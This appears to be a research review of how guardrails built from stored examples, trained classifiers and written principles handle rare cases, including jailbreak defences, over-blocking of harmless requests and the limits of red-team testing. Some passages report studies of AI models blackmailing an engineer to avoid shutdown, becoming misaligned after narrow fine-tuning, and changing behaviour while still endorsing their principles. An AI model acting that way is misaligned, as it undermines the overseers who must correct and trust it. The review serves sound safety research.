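In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a library of 50,000 plainly worded harmful requests, each with a refusal. With every new prompt, they gave the model a few of the most similar requests and their refusals. They tested four kinds of jailbreak that were not in the library on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The jailbreaks' average success rates fell from 34.9% to 2.5%, from 45.4% to 7.4%, from 33.3% to 15.9% and from 29.8% to 10.1%.

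The library probably worked because the search could still find stored requests on the same subject. In the paper's tests of three "in-the-wild" jailbreaks, the researchers first added 100 examples of each jailbreak to the library, so these tests measure how well the method repairs a known gap. For one of them, the paper also reports a test with a fixed set of examples that did not include that jailbreak. Its success rate fell only from 53.4% to about 41%, compared with 20.4% for retrieval after the researchers added the examples.

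Choi and colleagues tested kinds of jailbreak missing from the memory of the agent guardrail described earlier, which pairs conditions for blocking with conditions for permitting. In one experiment, they built the memory from a single kind of jailbreak. They scored the guardrail by F1, here the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests blocked and the share of harmless requests allowed. On chatbot requests, F1 was 80.8% for unseen kinds of jailbreak and 92.8% for the kind in memory. On agent tasks, it was 69.5% for unseen kinds and 79.0% for the kind in memory.

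Choi and colleagues summarise this as keeping 87% and 88% of the original performance. Those figures overstate the memory's benefit on unfamiliar cases because they include what the guard can do without any memory. In another experiment, the guard alone scored 60.5% on chatbot requests and 71.5% on agent tasks. Measured against those scores, the memory kept about 60% of its benefit on unseen jailbreaks against the chatbot and none of it on agent tasks. The comparison is rough because the scores for the guard alone come from a later version of the system and include some requests with no jailbreak, which are easier to judge.

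A second experiment is closer to how an operator would use such a guardrail. Choi and colleagues built the memory from five kinds of jailbreak and then sent it a stream of requests that used the sixth. They did this for each kind in turn, once with the memory frozen and once with the memory updating after each decision. Averaging their results over the six kinds gives:

| Test | Memory | Harmful requests allowed | Harmless requests refused |
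|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot requests | Frozen | 23.5% | 3.4% |
| Chatbot requests | Updating | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| Agent tasks | Frozen | 43.6% | 6.4% |
| Agent tasks | Updating | 20.0% | 13.8% |

The figures for the updating memory are from the end of the stream, after it had learned from many requests. Updating roughly halved the share of harmful requests that got through but also doubled refusals of harmless agent tasks. On the hardest kind of jailbreak for agents, the frozen memory let through 73.9% of harmful tasks and the updating memory let through 34.5%.

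This experiment is the most direct evidence that a library can learn a new kind of case as it arrives. However, the test conditions made learning easier. A separate language model reviewed every decision, so finding mistakes did not depend on user reports. Each harmful request also came with a matching harmless one, from which the memory could learn what to permit. In live use, a person or another system would have to supply the reviews and the matching requests.

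### Moving a memory to new test sets

*SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also guards agents. Its memory groups similar harmful examples and stores a prohibition for each group, paired with an exemption for harmless requests that resemble those examples. Liu and colleagues built the memory from one dataset and tested it on two others, which makes their test closer to Class-RAG's.

On AgentHarm, the set of agent tasks that Choi and colleagues also used, GPT-4o and two smaller models refused 87% to 93% of harmful tasks with the guardrail and 0% to 58% without it. The same design was much less effective on a broader benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench. On tasks where the agent acts in a simulated environment, the three models refused 38% to 62% of unsafe cases with the guardrail and 17% to 43% without it.

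The memory therefore helped on both test sets, without a collapse like Class-RAG's. But its success on the first set would have been a poor guide to its performance on the second. An operator who tests a library on only one outside dataset may learn little about how it will perform on the next source of traffic.

Liu and colleagues also used a language model to judge how relevant the retrieved material was to each request. When an ordinary similarity search returned its top three results, 78% of the material was irrelevant, compared with 26% for SafeHarbor's grouped memory. When the system searched a flat list instead of groups, one of the small models refused 49% of harmful tasks, down from 89%, and 37% of harmless ones, up from 9%. The stored examples were the same, so much of the outcome on unfamiliar tasks depended on how the system searched them.

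### Blocking harmless requests that look like stored attacks

Most of the figures so far concern harmful requests that get through. A library of attacks can also cause over-blocking, where the system refuses harmless requests like the nurse's because they resemble a stored attack.

The guardrail of Choi and colleagues refused fewer harmless agent tasks than its predecessors, but this advantage may not carry over to every model. It refused 7% to 14% of harmless tasks when guarding one model, Qwen3-8B. For four other open-weight models, refusal rates on harmless tasks ranged from 11% to 48% with the guardrail, compared with at most 6% without it.

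An experiment that built the system up in stages linked over-blocking to the form of the memory entries. With no memory, the guard allowed 36.2% of harmful agent tasks and refused 14.3% of harmless ones. Storing past requests with the guard's verdicts lowered both rates slightly, to 30.3% and 12.7%. Replacing these records with structured descriptions of attacks cut the harmful tasks allowed to 18.7% but more than doubled refusals of harmless ones, to 27.3%. Refusals fell back to 13.2% only when the system wrote each entry from a harmful request together with a harmless counterpart, but the share of harmful tasks allowed then rose to 22.3%.

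Liu and colleagues found a similar result. When they removed the exemptions from SafeHarbor, refusals of harmless tasks rose from 9.1% to 25.0%, while refusals of harmful ones rose only from 89.2% to 94.3%. Storing more attacks helped only up to a point. In a simplified version of the system, going from 250 to 1,000 attacks reduced refusals of harmless tasks from 19.3% to 8.0%, but going to 2,000 raised them to 14.2% and barely improved the blocking of harmful tasks. This is consistent with Class-RAG's steady improvement with library size, because each addition to Class-RAG's library included safe exemplars as well as unsafe ones.

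Adding a paired memory can even reduce over-blocking on prompts written by outsiders. Choi and colleagues tested theirs on two public collections of harmless prompts that deliberately resemble harmful ones. It cut refusals from 16.0% to 9.1% on one and from 56.9% to 33.5% on the other. However, a guard that refuses a third of such prompts would still turn away many people in the nurse's position.

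The library of Chen, Wei and colleagues contains only harmful requests and refusals, so one would expect this error. They checked for side effects with programming problems, school mathematics and general knowledge questions, and found almost no change on average. But these questions look nothing like the stored requests, and a fair test would have included questions like the nurse's.

### Where precedents are plentiful and where they are thin

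Testing a system on a new data source is different from testing it on rare cases. All of I2P++, including its most ordinary captions, came from a source that Class-RAG's original library did not cover, whereas a rare case may arrive among thousands of familiar ones from the same users. None of the studies above sorted its test cases by how many similar examples the library held, so they don't show how accuracy changes as such examples become scarce.

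Mazzoni and Failla (2026) come closest to such a comparison in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, which tested models that return a choice or a probability instead of free text. One task used Reddit comments, half of which broke a named rule of their community. The model had to pick the broken rule or answer "No rules broken". It had access to the community's written rules, the five most similar past decisions from the same community, or both.

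Mazzoni and Failla ran this first on the six communities with the most data and then on a test set that covers all the available communities. The table shows how often the stronger of their two models, Jev, named the right rule when a comment did break one:

| Information given to the model | Six largest communities | All communities |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules only | 37.1% | 35.3% |
| Precedents only | 63.9% | 26.5% |
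| Rules and precedents | 62.3% | 43.9% |

Precedents alone were far better than rules alone in the large communities but worse across all communities, probably because smaller communities offer fewer precedents for each rule. However, the two tests also involved different communities and rules. In the first, the model could draw on nearly all other decisions in the community, while in the second it could draw only on a separate training set. So the table fits the pessimists' view that precedents fail where there are few of them, but doesn't prove it.

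The precedents-only setting could also fail silently. The model could choose only "No rules broken" or a rule broken in one of the five retrieved precedents. If none of the five involved the rule that a comment broke, the model could only pick a wrong rule or clear the comment. If it cleared the comment, the result would look the same as for a comment that broke no rule.

Across all communities, switching from rules to precedents raised overall accuracy from 48.4% to 58.3%, even though the model identified fewer violations. Accuracy rose because half the comments broke no rules, and the model became much better at clearing those. A moderator who looked only at overall accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the drop in violations identified.

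Precedents can also reduce accuracy when they are plentiful. Mazzoni and Failla had their weaker model, Laya, judge whether posts in two collections were offensive, and gave it the five most similar posts from the same collection as precedents. With the precedents, Laya's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 52.9% on one collection and from 56.1% to 43.3% on the other, while Jev's rose on both. A system therefore needs a model that can use precedents well in addition to a good library of them.

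*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content? (2026)* reports that a few harm labels account for the vast majority of all labels applied on the social network Bluesky. A moderation filter could therefore fail on most other kinds of harm and still have a high average score.

### Did anyone get a warning?

These studies also provide little evidence on whether the systems flagged their errors. Class-RAG always returns a probability, so an operator could send borderline prompts to a reviewer. But on I2P++ with the original library, ranking prompts by that probability was only slightly better than ordering them at random, so reviewing the highest-scoring prompts would have uncovered few more unsafe ones than reviewing a random sample.

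Choi and colleagues' guardrail checks whether its stored entries apply to a case and normally discards those that do not. If none apply, it still passes the two nearest entries to the guard, and the system returns "safe" or "unsafe" as usual.

SafeHarbor has a shortcut that could also hide errors. A request skips the language model's judgement if it scores low for harm and closely resembles a stored harmless example, so a harmful request that takes this route will leave no sign that anything was wrong. With the strict settings that Liu and colleagues recommend, fewer than 0.5% of harmful requests took the shortcut, compared with up to 6.25% with looser settings.

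*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a moderation system from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu that sends a post to a human reviewer if none of the 16 exemplars it retrieves is similar enough. Each exemplar has its own similarity threshold and votes only on posts that meet it. On posts about hostility between men and women, CaseLaw averaged 84.6% precision and 83.9% recall over four levels of risk, compared with 79.5% and 78.6% for Class-RAG.

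Those posts were familiar ones, since the test set came from the same collection as the 40,000 posts available for the library. Lu and colleagues say that larger libraries cover rare risks better, but their main results group posts by level of risk, not by rarity. The results also omit the share of posts that went to reviewers and how many of the system's errors were among them. The published precision and recall would fit a system that catches most of its mistakes by referring, say, 2% of posts to reviewers, or one that refers just as many and catches hardly any.

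## Do rules or trained classifiers handle rare cases better than stored examples?

A library's failures on unfamiliar cases are a reason to prefer rules or trained classifiers only if those do better on the same cases. Class-RAG did badly on I2P++ with its original library, but a classifier fine-tuned on data from the same source, without a library, did even worse.

How well a mechanism handles rare cases depends largely on how it generalises from past verdicts. Exemplar-based generalisation compares a new case with past ones on all their features and applies the verdicts of the most similar. Rule-based generalisation uses only the few features that explain the past verdicts. A nearest-neighbour vote is purely exemplar-based and a written rule is purely rule-based, while trained classifiers and language models can generalise either way.

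### A test that separates rules from similarity

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted a test from cognitive psychology that reveals which way a learner works. Their illustration used coloured shapes, but the hospice nurse's question can take the same form:

| Who asks | Drug | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Morphine | Block |
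| Member of the public | Insulin | Block |
| Pharmacist | Insulin | Allow |
| Nurse | Morphine | ? |

In the three decided cases, the verdict depends only on whether a clinician is asking. A rule-based learner therefore allows the nurse's question. An exemplar-based learner has conflicting evidence, because the question involves the same drug as a blocked case and the same type of asker as an allowed one.

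The blocked morphine question is what separates the two learners. Without it, both would allow the nurse's question, since the pharmacist's is the only stored case that resembles it at all. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore measure

reliance on exemplars = accuracy without that case − accuracy with it

A purely rule-based learner scores 0. A learner that goes from always being right to tossing a coin scores 0.5.

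A real library would make the vote uneven. If it held ten blocked morphine questions and one allowed question from a pharmacist, all equally far from the nurse's, "block" would get 91% of a nearest-neighbour vote, while the rule would still give the right answer.

But rules have trouble with exceptions. Suppose a nurse asks how much morphine a coroner would fail to notice. The rule "allow clinicians" would let the question through, but a system that had stored one example of such a question might block it. Dasgupta and colleagues expect exemplar-based learners to do poorly on new combinations of familiar features, and rule-based learners to over-generalise when the data have a long tail. Rare cases include both new combinations and exceptions, so neither method should do better on all of them.

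### Where the examples sit

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested whether transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, generalise differently from information in their weights than from information in their context. The weights are the parameters set by training, and the context is the text the model reads before answering. A trained classifier holds what it has learned in its weights, while a filter like Class-RAG also puts exemplars in the model's context.

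They began with small transformers trained from scratch on artificial items. Each item was a list of 64 numbers, with half the list for each of two features. To test learning stored in the weights, they kept every label fixed during training, then tested the networks on a combination of features held back from training. The networks always followed the rule. To test learning from context, they first trained networks on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, which taught the networks to read labels off the examples in each sequence. They then showed these networks 12 labelled examples that left out one combination and asked about that combination. The networks chose evenly between the two competing labels, as a purely exemplar-based learner would.

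Language models behaved differently. Chan and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter model the same puzzle in words, with shapes and colours as features and nonsense words as labels. The model tended to favour colour regardless of which feature predicted the label, so they compared its answers with a control in which both features predicted the label equally well. The model relied on the predictive feature more than it did in the control, so it was partly inferring a rule from its context. A 7-billion-parameter model did this less, and a 1-billion-parameter model worked almost purely by similarity.

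Scale alone may not explain the trend. Adding layers to the small transformers did not make them more rule-based, but training them on sequences that required a rule did. Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many rule-like patterns, which only larger models pick up.

This is good news for filters that pass exemplars to a language model, since a stronger model is more likely to detect that the asker's role decides the verdict. But the evidence is from 2022 and comes from puzzles with two clear-cut features. The model also needs contrasting examples. If the search for the nurse's question returns only blocked overdose questions, the model must rely on its own knowledge or a written rule to treat clinicians differently.

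We also can't assume that knowledge learned in training is always rule-like. In a simple task with two numerical features, Dasgupta and colleagues found that ordinary neural networks behaved in a way that fell between a linear model, which followed the rule, and a similarity-based method. Larger networks relied more on exemplars in this task, the opposite of the trend in language models.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studies models that misbehave on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code. In all twelve settings tested, the fine-tuning had less effect on questions that were further from the training data in the original model's internal representation. If the good behaviour produced by safety training fades with distance in the same way, safety training also leaves some situations uncovered, and operators have no library of examples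 to inspect for gaps.

### Trained classifiers on unseen risks

The most direct test of a trained classifier removes whole topics from its training data. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, did this with LEG, a small classifier that labels prompts safe or unsafe and marks the words behind its decision. They picked four risk topics at random, deleted every training prompt about them, and retrained the classifier. These are its F1 scores, here the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

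| Topic | Topic in training data | Topic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |

Results on three of the four topics hardly changed, a much better result than Class-RAG's on I2P++. These three probably had similar topics in the remaining data, which still included a separate one about causing material harm through misinformation. Copyright has few similar topics, and a request to reproduce a novel does not sound dangerous.

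Judging by its copyright scores, the classifier caught about 77% of the unsafe copyright prompts when it had trained on the topic and 45% when it had not. This estimate assumes that precision within the topic is perfect, so that the score depends only on recall. That should hold because the topic labels apply only to unsafe prompts. The two scores are consistent with a test of just 31 prompts, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The classifier labeled the prompts it missed "safe" and gave no sign that the topic was new.

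Changing the source of the prompts lowered LEG's score more than removing most topics did. After training on one collection, the same version of LEG scored 86.9 on that collection's own test prompts, 82.1 on a second collection, and 55.3 on a third, which contains real conversations with chatbots. The 82.1 is somewhat inflated, because about 10% of the second collection's test prompts shared nearly all their words with a training prompt.

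The training data also affected over-blocking. Islam and Surdeanu tested LEG on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. LEG wrongly flagged 5.6% of them after training on one collection and 40.0% after training on another. A trained classifier can therefore be as likely as a library of stored attacks to wrongly refuse the nurse, and its mistake is harder to fix because no single stored example caused it.

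A classifier might notice that a risk is new even if it cannot name it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ProGuard* by deleting half the categories from lists of known risks, then showing models unsafe text and images and asking whether each fitted a remaining category. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, both now old models, tended to force new risks into existing categories. Across seven test sets, F1 scores ranged from 15 to 43 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 32 to 57 for GPT-4o-mini.

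A model can put a risk in the wrong category and still label it unsafe. Both models scored about 90 on average when they only had to label text prompts safe or unsafe. But the operator gets no warning that a new kind of risk has appeared, because the report lists it under an existing category.

ProGuard, Yu and colleagues' model, did better because its training included incomplete lists and rewarded it for recognising what was missing. Its larger version scored between 57 and 68, which is still modest. A model that always answered "none of these" would score about 67 if half the test cases belonged to deleted categories.

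Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EnvTrap*, report the strongest transfer, though in robots instead of text. They rearranged ordinary objects so that a routine action became dangerous, as when a robot told to clear a desk removes something holding up a heavy object. Five robot control systems triggered the hazard in 79% to 93% of these scenes. A guard trained to predict the consequences of each action cut this to between 4% and 10%. The rate was only about one percentage point higher on scenario templates left out of training.

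The excluded templates were new arrangements but not necessarily new kinds of hazard, since the whole benchmark covers seven categories of trap. They are more like the nurse's question, which combines a familiar type of asker with a familiar drug, than like a risk nobody has thought of. The result fits the view that trained systems can handle new combinations well.

### Do reasons travel further than demonstrations?

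A written principle can cover a case nobody has an example of, if the model knows how to apply it. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. According to its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the document replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. The idea is that a model that understands the reasons can apply them to situations the text does not mention.

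*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's main experimental evidence for teaching models the reasons for good behaviour. The researchers studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could do something unethical to reach its goal, such as blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated responses under instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

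The assistant avoided the unethical action in both training sets, so the gain probably came from the reasoning it gave. But both sets closely resembled the test, so the comparison is weak evidence about unfamiliar cases. In a third, more relevant dataset, users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant gives a careful answer in line with the constitution. The assistant faces no dilemma and takes no action itself. Training on this data matched the best result from the test-like scenarios with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

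The most important step in producing the advice data was having Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that step, misbehaviour stayed at 19% instead of falling to about 1%. The rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the explanation, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from giving reasons. It also does not compare the new constitution with the list it replaced.

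Kutasov and colleagues also describe how training on demonstrations can hide a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in a blackmail test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail when tested. But it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations far from its training data, so the blackmail test alone would have made the problem look solved.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is less favourable. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow rules they have read about but not practised. They invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes under a charter with seven clauses. They first trained the models on documents about the whole charter, then on example decisions that involved only five of the clauses.

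The models learned those five clauses fully, with or without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, the larger model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Even these gains depended partly on examples. The documents included stories of models applying the two clauses, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced those stories with plain descriptions.

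In another experiment, the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice in all 8,192 training examples. GLM-4.5-Air then followed the charter 90% of the time when the two conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of those examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, compliance fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

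A library of stored examples has an advantage over a trained model when some examples are mislabeled. If 2% of the library's examples have the wrong verdict, they affect only the cases that retrieve them, and an operator can find and correct them. In a trained model, a few mislabeled examples can alter the rule it applies to every case.

The two studies partly agree. Kutasov and colleagues think that principles and demonstrations work best together, and Baines and colleagues found that documents help most when the later examples cover all the rules. The charter experiments were set in an invented world and used a simpler training process than the leading laboratories do, so the percentages may not hold in other settings.

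Another option is to train a model to apply principles, then supply the principles when it is in use. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained this way followed new principles better than models that only received them as instructions. They also committed fewer serious violations, including in finance and medicine, which their training did not cover. If this result holds up, quick updating is no longer an advantage of libraries of stored examples, because an operator could add a sentence about clinicians to the principles as easily as an example to a library.

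### What courts do when precedents run out

Courts have long had to decide cases unlike any earlier one. A judge who declines to follow a precedent has to distinguish it by naming a difference between the cases that justifies a different result. If no precedent settles the question, lawyers call the case one of first impression. The court normally says so, then reasons from principles, policy and more distant analogies.

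In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares this practice with AI alignment. He argues that judges rely more on values the more a new case differs from precedent, and that their reasons then guide later users of the decision. An ordinary retrieval filter returns the nearest cases and a verdict whether or not those cases settle the matter, without weighing values or giving reasons. Chen and Zhang's procedure lets a reviewer reject precedents, but it still follows the nearest one if the reviewer rejects them all.

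Caputo draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who defends reasoning by analogy but concedes that it needs an outside theory of which similarities matter, because any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others. A nurse and a poisoner may both ask about a dangerous dose of morphine, and the similarity between their questions doesn't show that the difference in their roles matters more. A critic can add that analogy gives the least guidance when a case is unlike any precedent, because the judge can then choose whichever comparison suits the desired result.

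Sunstein replies that general principles constrain judges even less. A principle general enough to cover every case can justify almost anything. His example is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilise people against their will. Justice Holmes cited analogies, but Sunstein thinks his real argument was a broad appeal to public welfare, which Holmes did not test against other precedents.

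Narrower rules leave gaps. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued that this happens because rule writers cannot foresee all the facts and have not settled what they want in situations they never imagined. A rule against discussing lethal doses, written by someone who was not thinking of hospices, fails the nurse just as an example library with no clinicians does. Vague terms in AI constitutions cause similar trouble. Caputo points out that a model told to be "just" will apply whatever meaning it absorbed from its training data, which is hard to predict in a new context.

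The reasons attached to a case help with both problems. In some communities, people cover their heads at prayer out of piety, and in others they uncover them for the same reason. The actions alone seem contradictory, but someone who knew the reason could work out what piety requires in a third place. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) makes the same point about the data used to train chatbots. A person may prefer one answer to another for several unrelated or even conflicting reasons, so the choice alone does not determine a principle.

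This is a problem for alignment by precedent. Part of its appeal is that people who disagree about principles can still agree on a verdict, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. One reviewer might block a question about lethal doses to prevent murder, and another to prevent suicide. Their agreement is enough to decide the next similar question. But when the nurse asks, the two concerns may support different answers, and a bare "block" label doesn't record either concern.

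### Combining cases with rules

An unusual exception needs a stored example, because nobody would have thought to write a rule for it. An operator can also see and correct a stored case. But most requests combine familiar features in new ways, and no library can hold every combination, so rules suit these cases better. A mechanism that has to handle both kinds of rare case therefore has reason to use both methods.

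Caputo proposes one such combination. Members of the public would choose principles, a language model would generate difficult cases to test them, and the public would decide those cases and explain their decisions. Those decisions and explanations would then serve as fixed references for what the principles mean. In the method of Feng and colleagues, by contrast, experts choose which facts to vary. Caputo, who has since begun working with that team, argues that their method can teach a model that a user's age matters but gives little guidance on facts the experts did not consider. Covering every relevant fact by example alone would take an impractically large set of cases. His own proposal is also untested.

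Mazzoni and Failla's Reddit experiment gives some support for combining rules with stored examples. Adding written rules to the precedents helped their stronger model in the test across all communities, but made almost no difference in the test on the six largest, where precedents were plentiful. This fits the idea that rules mainly help where precedents are scarce, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

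A guardrail can implement the combination in several ways. Choi and colleagues store conditions for blocking and permitting, and *LiSA* compares raw cases with policies abstracted from them. A filter could also store the whole case, the fact that decided it, and the reason that fact mattered. The pharmacist's entry might record that the filter allowed the insulin question because safe dosing was part of the asker's job. A model could extend that reason to the nurse without extending it to a nurse who asks what a coroner would miss.

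When no stored case applies, a filter built on examples could fall back on its written principles, as a court does. That would probably improve its decisions, but it could make gaps in the stored cases harder to see, because a fluent argument from principle looks much the same with or without a supporting precedent. The filter would need to record that it had found no precedent, as a court does when it announces a case of first impression.

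## Why do ordinary tests miss failures on rare cases?

An operator who tests one of these mechanisms will probably look first at its overall accuracy. That figure is an average in which each kind of situation counts in proportion to how often it occurs:

overall accuracy = share of kind 1 × accuracy on kind 1 + share of kind 2 × accuracy on kind 2 + …

If rare kinds of cases make up 2% of traffic and a filter gets half of them wrong, those errors lower its overall accuracy by only one percentage point, for example from 96% to 95%. On a test of 1,000 random cases, chance alone typically shifts the score by about 0.7 points, so the operator could easily overlook the difference. But if the filter makes a million decisions a day, that one point amounts to 10,000 wrong decisions daily.

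Looking at the rare cases separately doesn't help much if the test is small. A random test of 1,000 cases will contain about 20 rare ones. If there are hundreds of kinds of rare case, most of them won't appear in the test.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the operator collects n cases of one rare kind and the filter gets them all right. If its true failure rate on that kind is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

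(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation 3/n, known as the rule of three, works well above about 30 cases. The exact formula gives:

| Cases tested, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

A filter that correctly allows five questions from hospice nurses might therefore still refuse almost half of such questions. If these questions make up one case in 10,000, the operator would have to look through about 50,000 random cases to find even five.

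*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to benchmarks of harmful prompts. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts in one widely used benchmark, so passing is very weak evidence against failures this rare. Kaur still argues against dismissing such tests, because passing is strong evidence against common failures. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in a hundred would pass only 0.5% of the time.

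The bound assumes that the test cases are independent, but many benchmarks contain families of paraphrases. A model that handles one paraphrase correctly will tend to handle the others correctly too. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective number of cases = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

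Testing many kinds of cases at once loosens the bounds further. If the filter passes five cases of each of 100 kinds, the 45% bound holds for any one kind, but it will probably be wrong for some of them. The simplest correction raises each bound to 78% so that all 100 hold together with 95% confidence. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same difficulty in safety certification, where engineers monitor many possible failures and most have never occurred.

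### When the average hides the worst group

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) shows how large the hidden failures can be. It reports worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where a system does worst. In one task, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The researchers had placed most waterbirds on water backgrounds and most landbirds on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. The other tasks were identifying hair colour in celebrity photographs and judging whether one sentence contradicts another.

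With ordinary training, the networks got at least 99.9% of the training examples right in every group. Their accuracy on new examples was much less even. The table compares it with the accuracy of a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO:

| Task | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
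| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples. Group DRO instead minimises the average error of whichever group currently has the highest. Group DRO alone made little difference in two of the three tasks, because a network that fits every training example has no group with high training error left to improve. For the table, the researchers therefore stopped training the Group DRO networks before they could fit every example, but trained the ordinary networks to the end.

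Stopping early did not help ordinary training. On the birds task, an ordinary network stopped early averaged 93.8% accuracy but scored 6.7% on its worst group. The Group DRO network averaged 93.2% and scored 86.0% on its worst group, so someone who compared only averages would have preferred the ordinary network.

The hospice nurse's question resembles a picture of a waterbird on land. Questions about dangerous doses of morphine usually get the verdict "block", just as land backgrounds usually appear with landbirds. The networks scored almost perfectly on their training data, much as a library returns the right verdict for every case it stores. But the networks were image and text classifiers trained on data with only four or six groups, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to a library. Even the smallest group had 56 training examples, far more than a library has for most rare kinds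 of case.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and measuring worst-group accuracy requires group labels for the test examples. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens without those group labels. Hidden stratification means that a labelled class contains unrecognised subgroups on which a model performs differently.

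Their most worrying example was a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model did worse on untreated patients, who were in more danger.

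A model that detects hip fractures had a similar problem on a smaller scale. It found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures were 6% of the total but about a third of the fractures it missed.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the important subgroups in advance and label the test cases, but they may not think of every subgroup. Reviewers can look for patterns in the model's errors, which is how a radiologist noticed the chest drains, but they may miss a pattern that occurs only a few times. A computer can group cases that the model represents similarly and compare the groups' error rates. This worked quite well on the X-rays of collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. On another set of X-rays, the two groups contained almost the same mix of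 subgroups.

More recent papers describe the same obstacles. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that important failures do not always match the information developers record about each case. A moderation log, for instance, might record a question's language and subject but not the asker's job. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) says that networks learn to ignore features that seem irrelevant to their task, so grouping cases by the network's representation may not separate the cases that matter.

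That last problem is especially serious for exemplar libraries. If an embedding places the nurse's question among those of would-be poisoners, the filter will retrieve the wrong exemplars. An operator who uses the same embedding to search for hidden groups will also find the question in the poisoners' group, where it looks like an ordinary blocked request. A search that used a different embedding, or a language model that lists who is asking and why, would have a better chance of separating the nurse from the poisoners.

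### Uneven results in safety tests

In safety tests with labelled categories, a model's scores can also differ widely between categories. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 language models and compared each model's best and worst categories within a test. The average gap was 47.0 points for resistance to jailbreaks, 41.1 for answering harmless prompts that a model might wrongly refuse, and 16.8 for recognising and refusing harmful content. Grok 3, now an old model, averaged 94.0 on the harmful-content tests, but in one of them it scored above 90 in two categories and below 70 in three others.

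Some of this spread may be chance. If a model is 90% accurate in each of ten categories and the test has 20 prompts per category, the gap between its best and worst scores will average about 20 points. The larger gaps probably reflect real weaknesses, but a gap is hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts were used. The study tested chat models, so it doesn't show how uneven a library would be.

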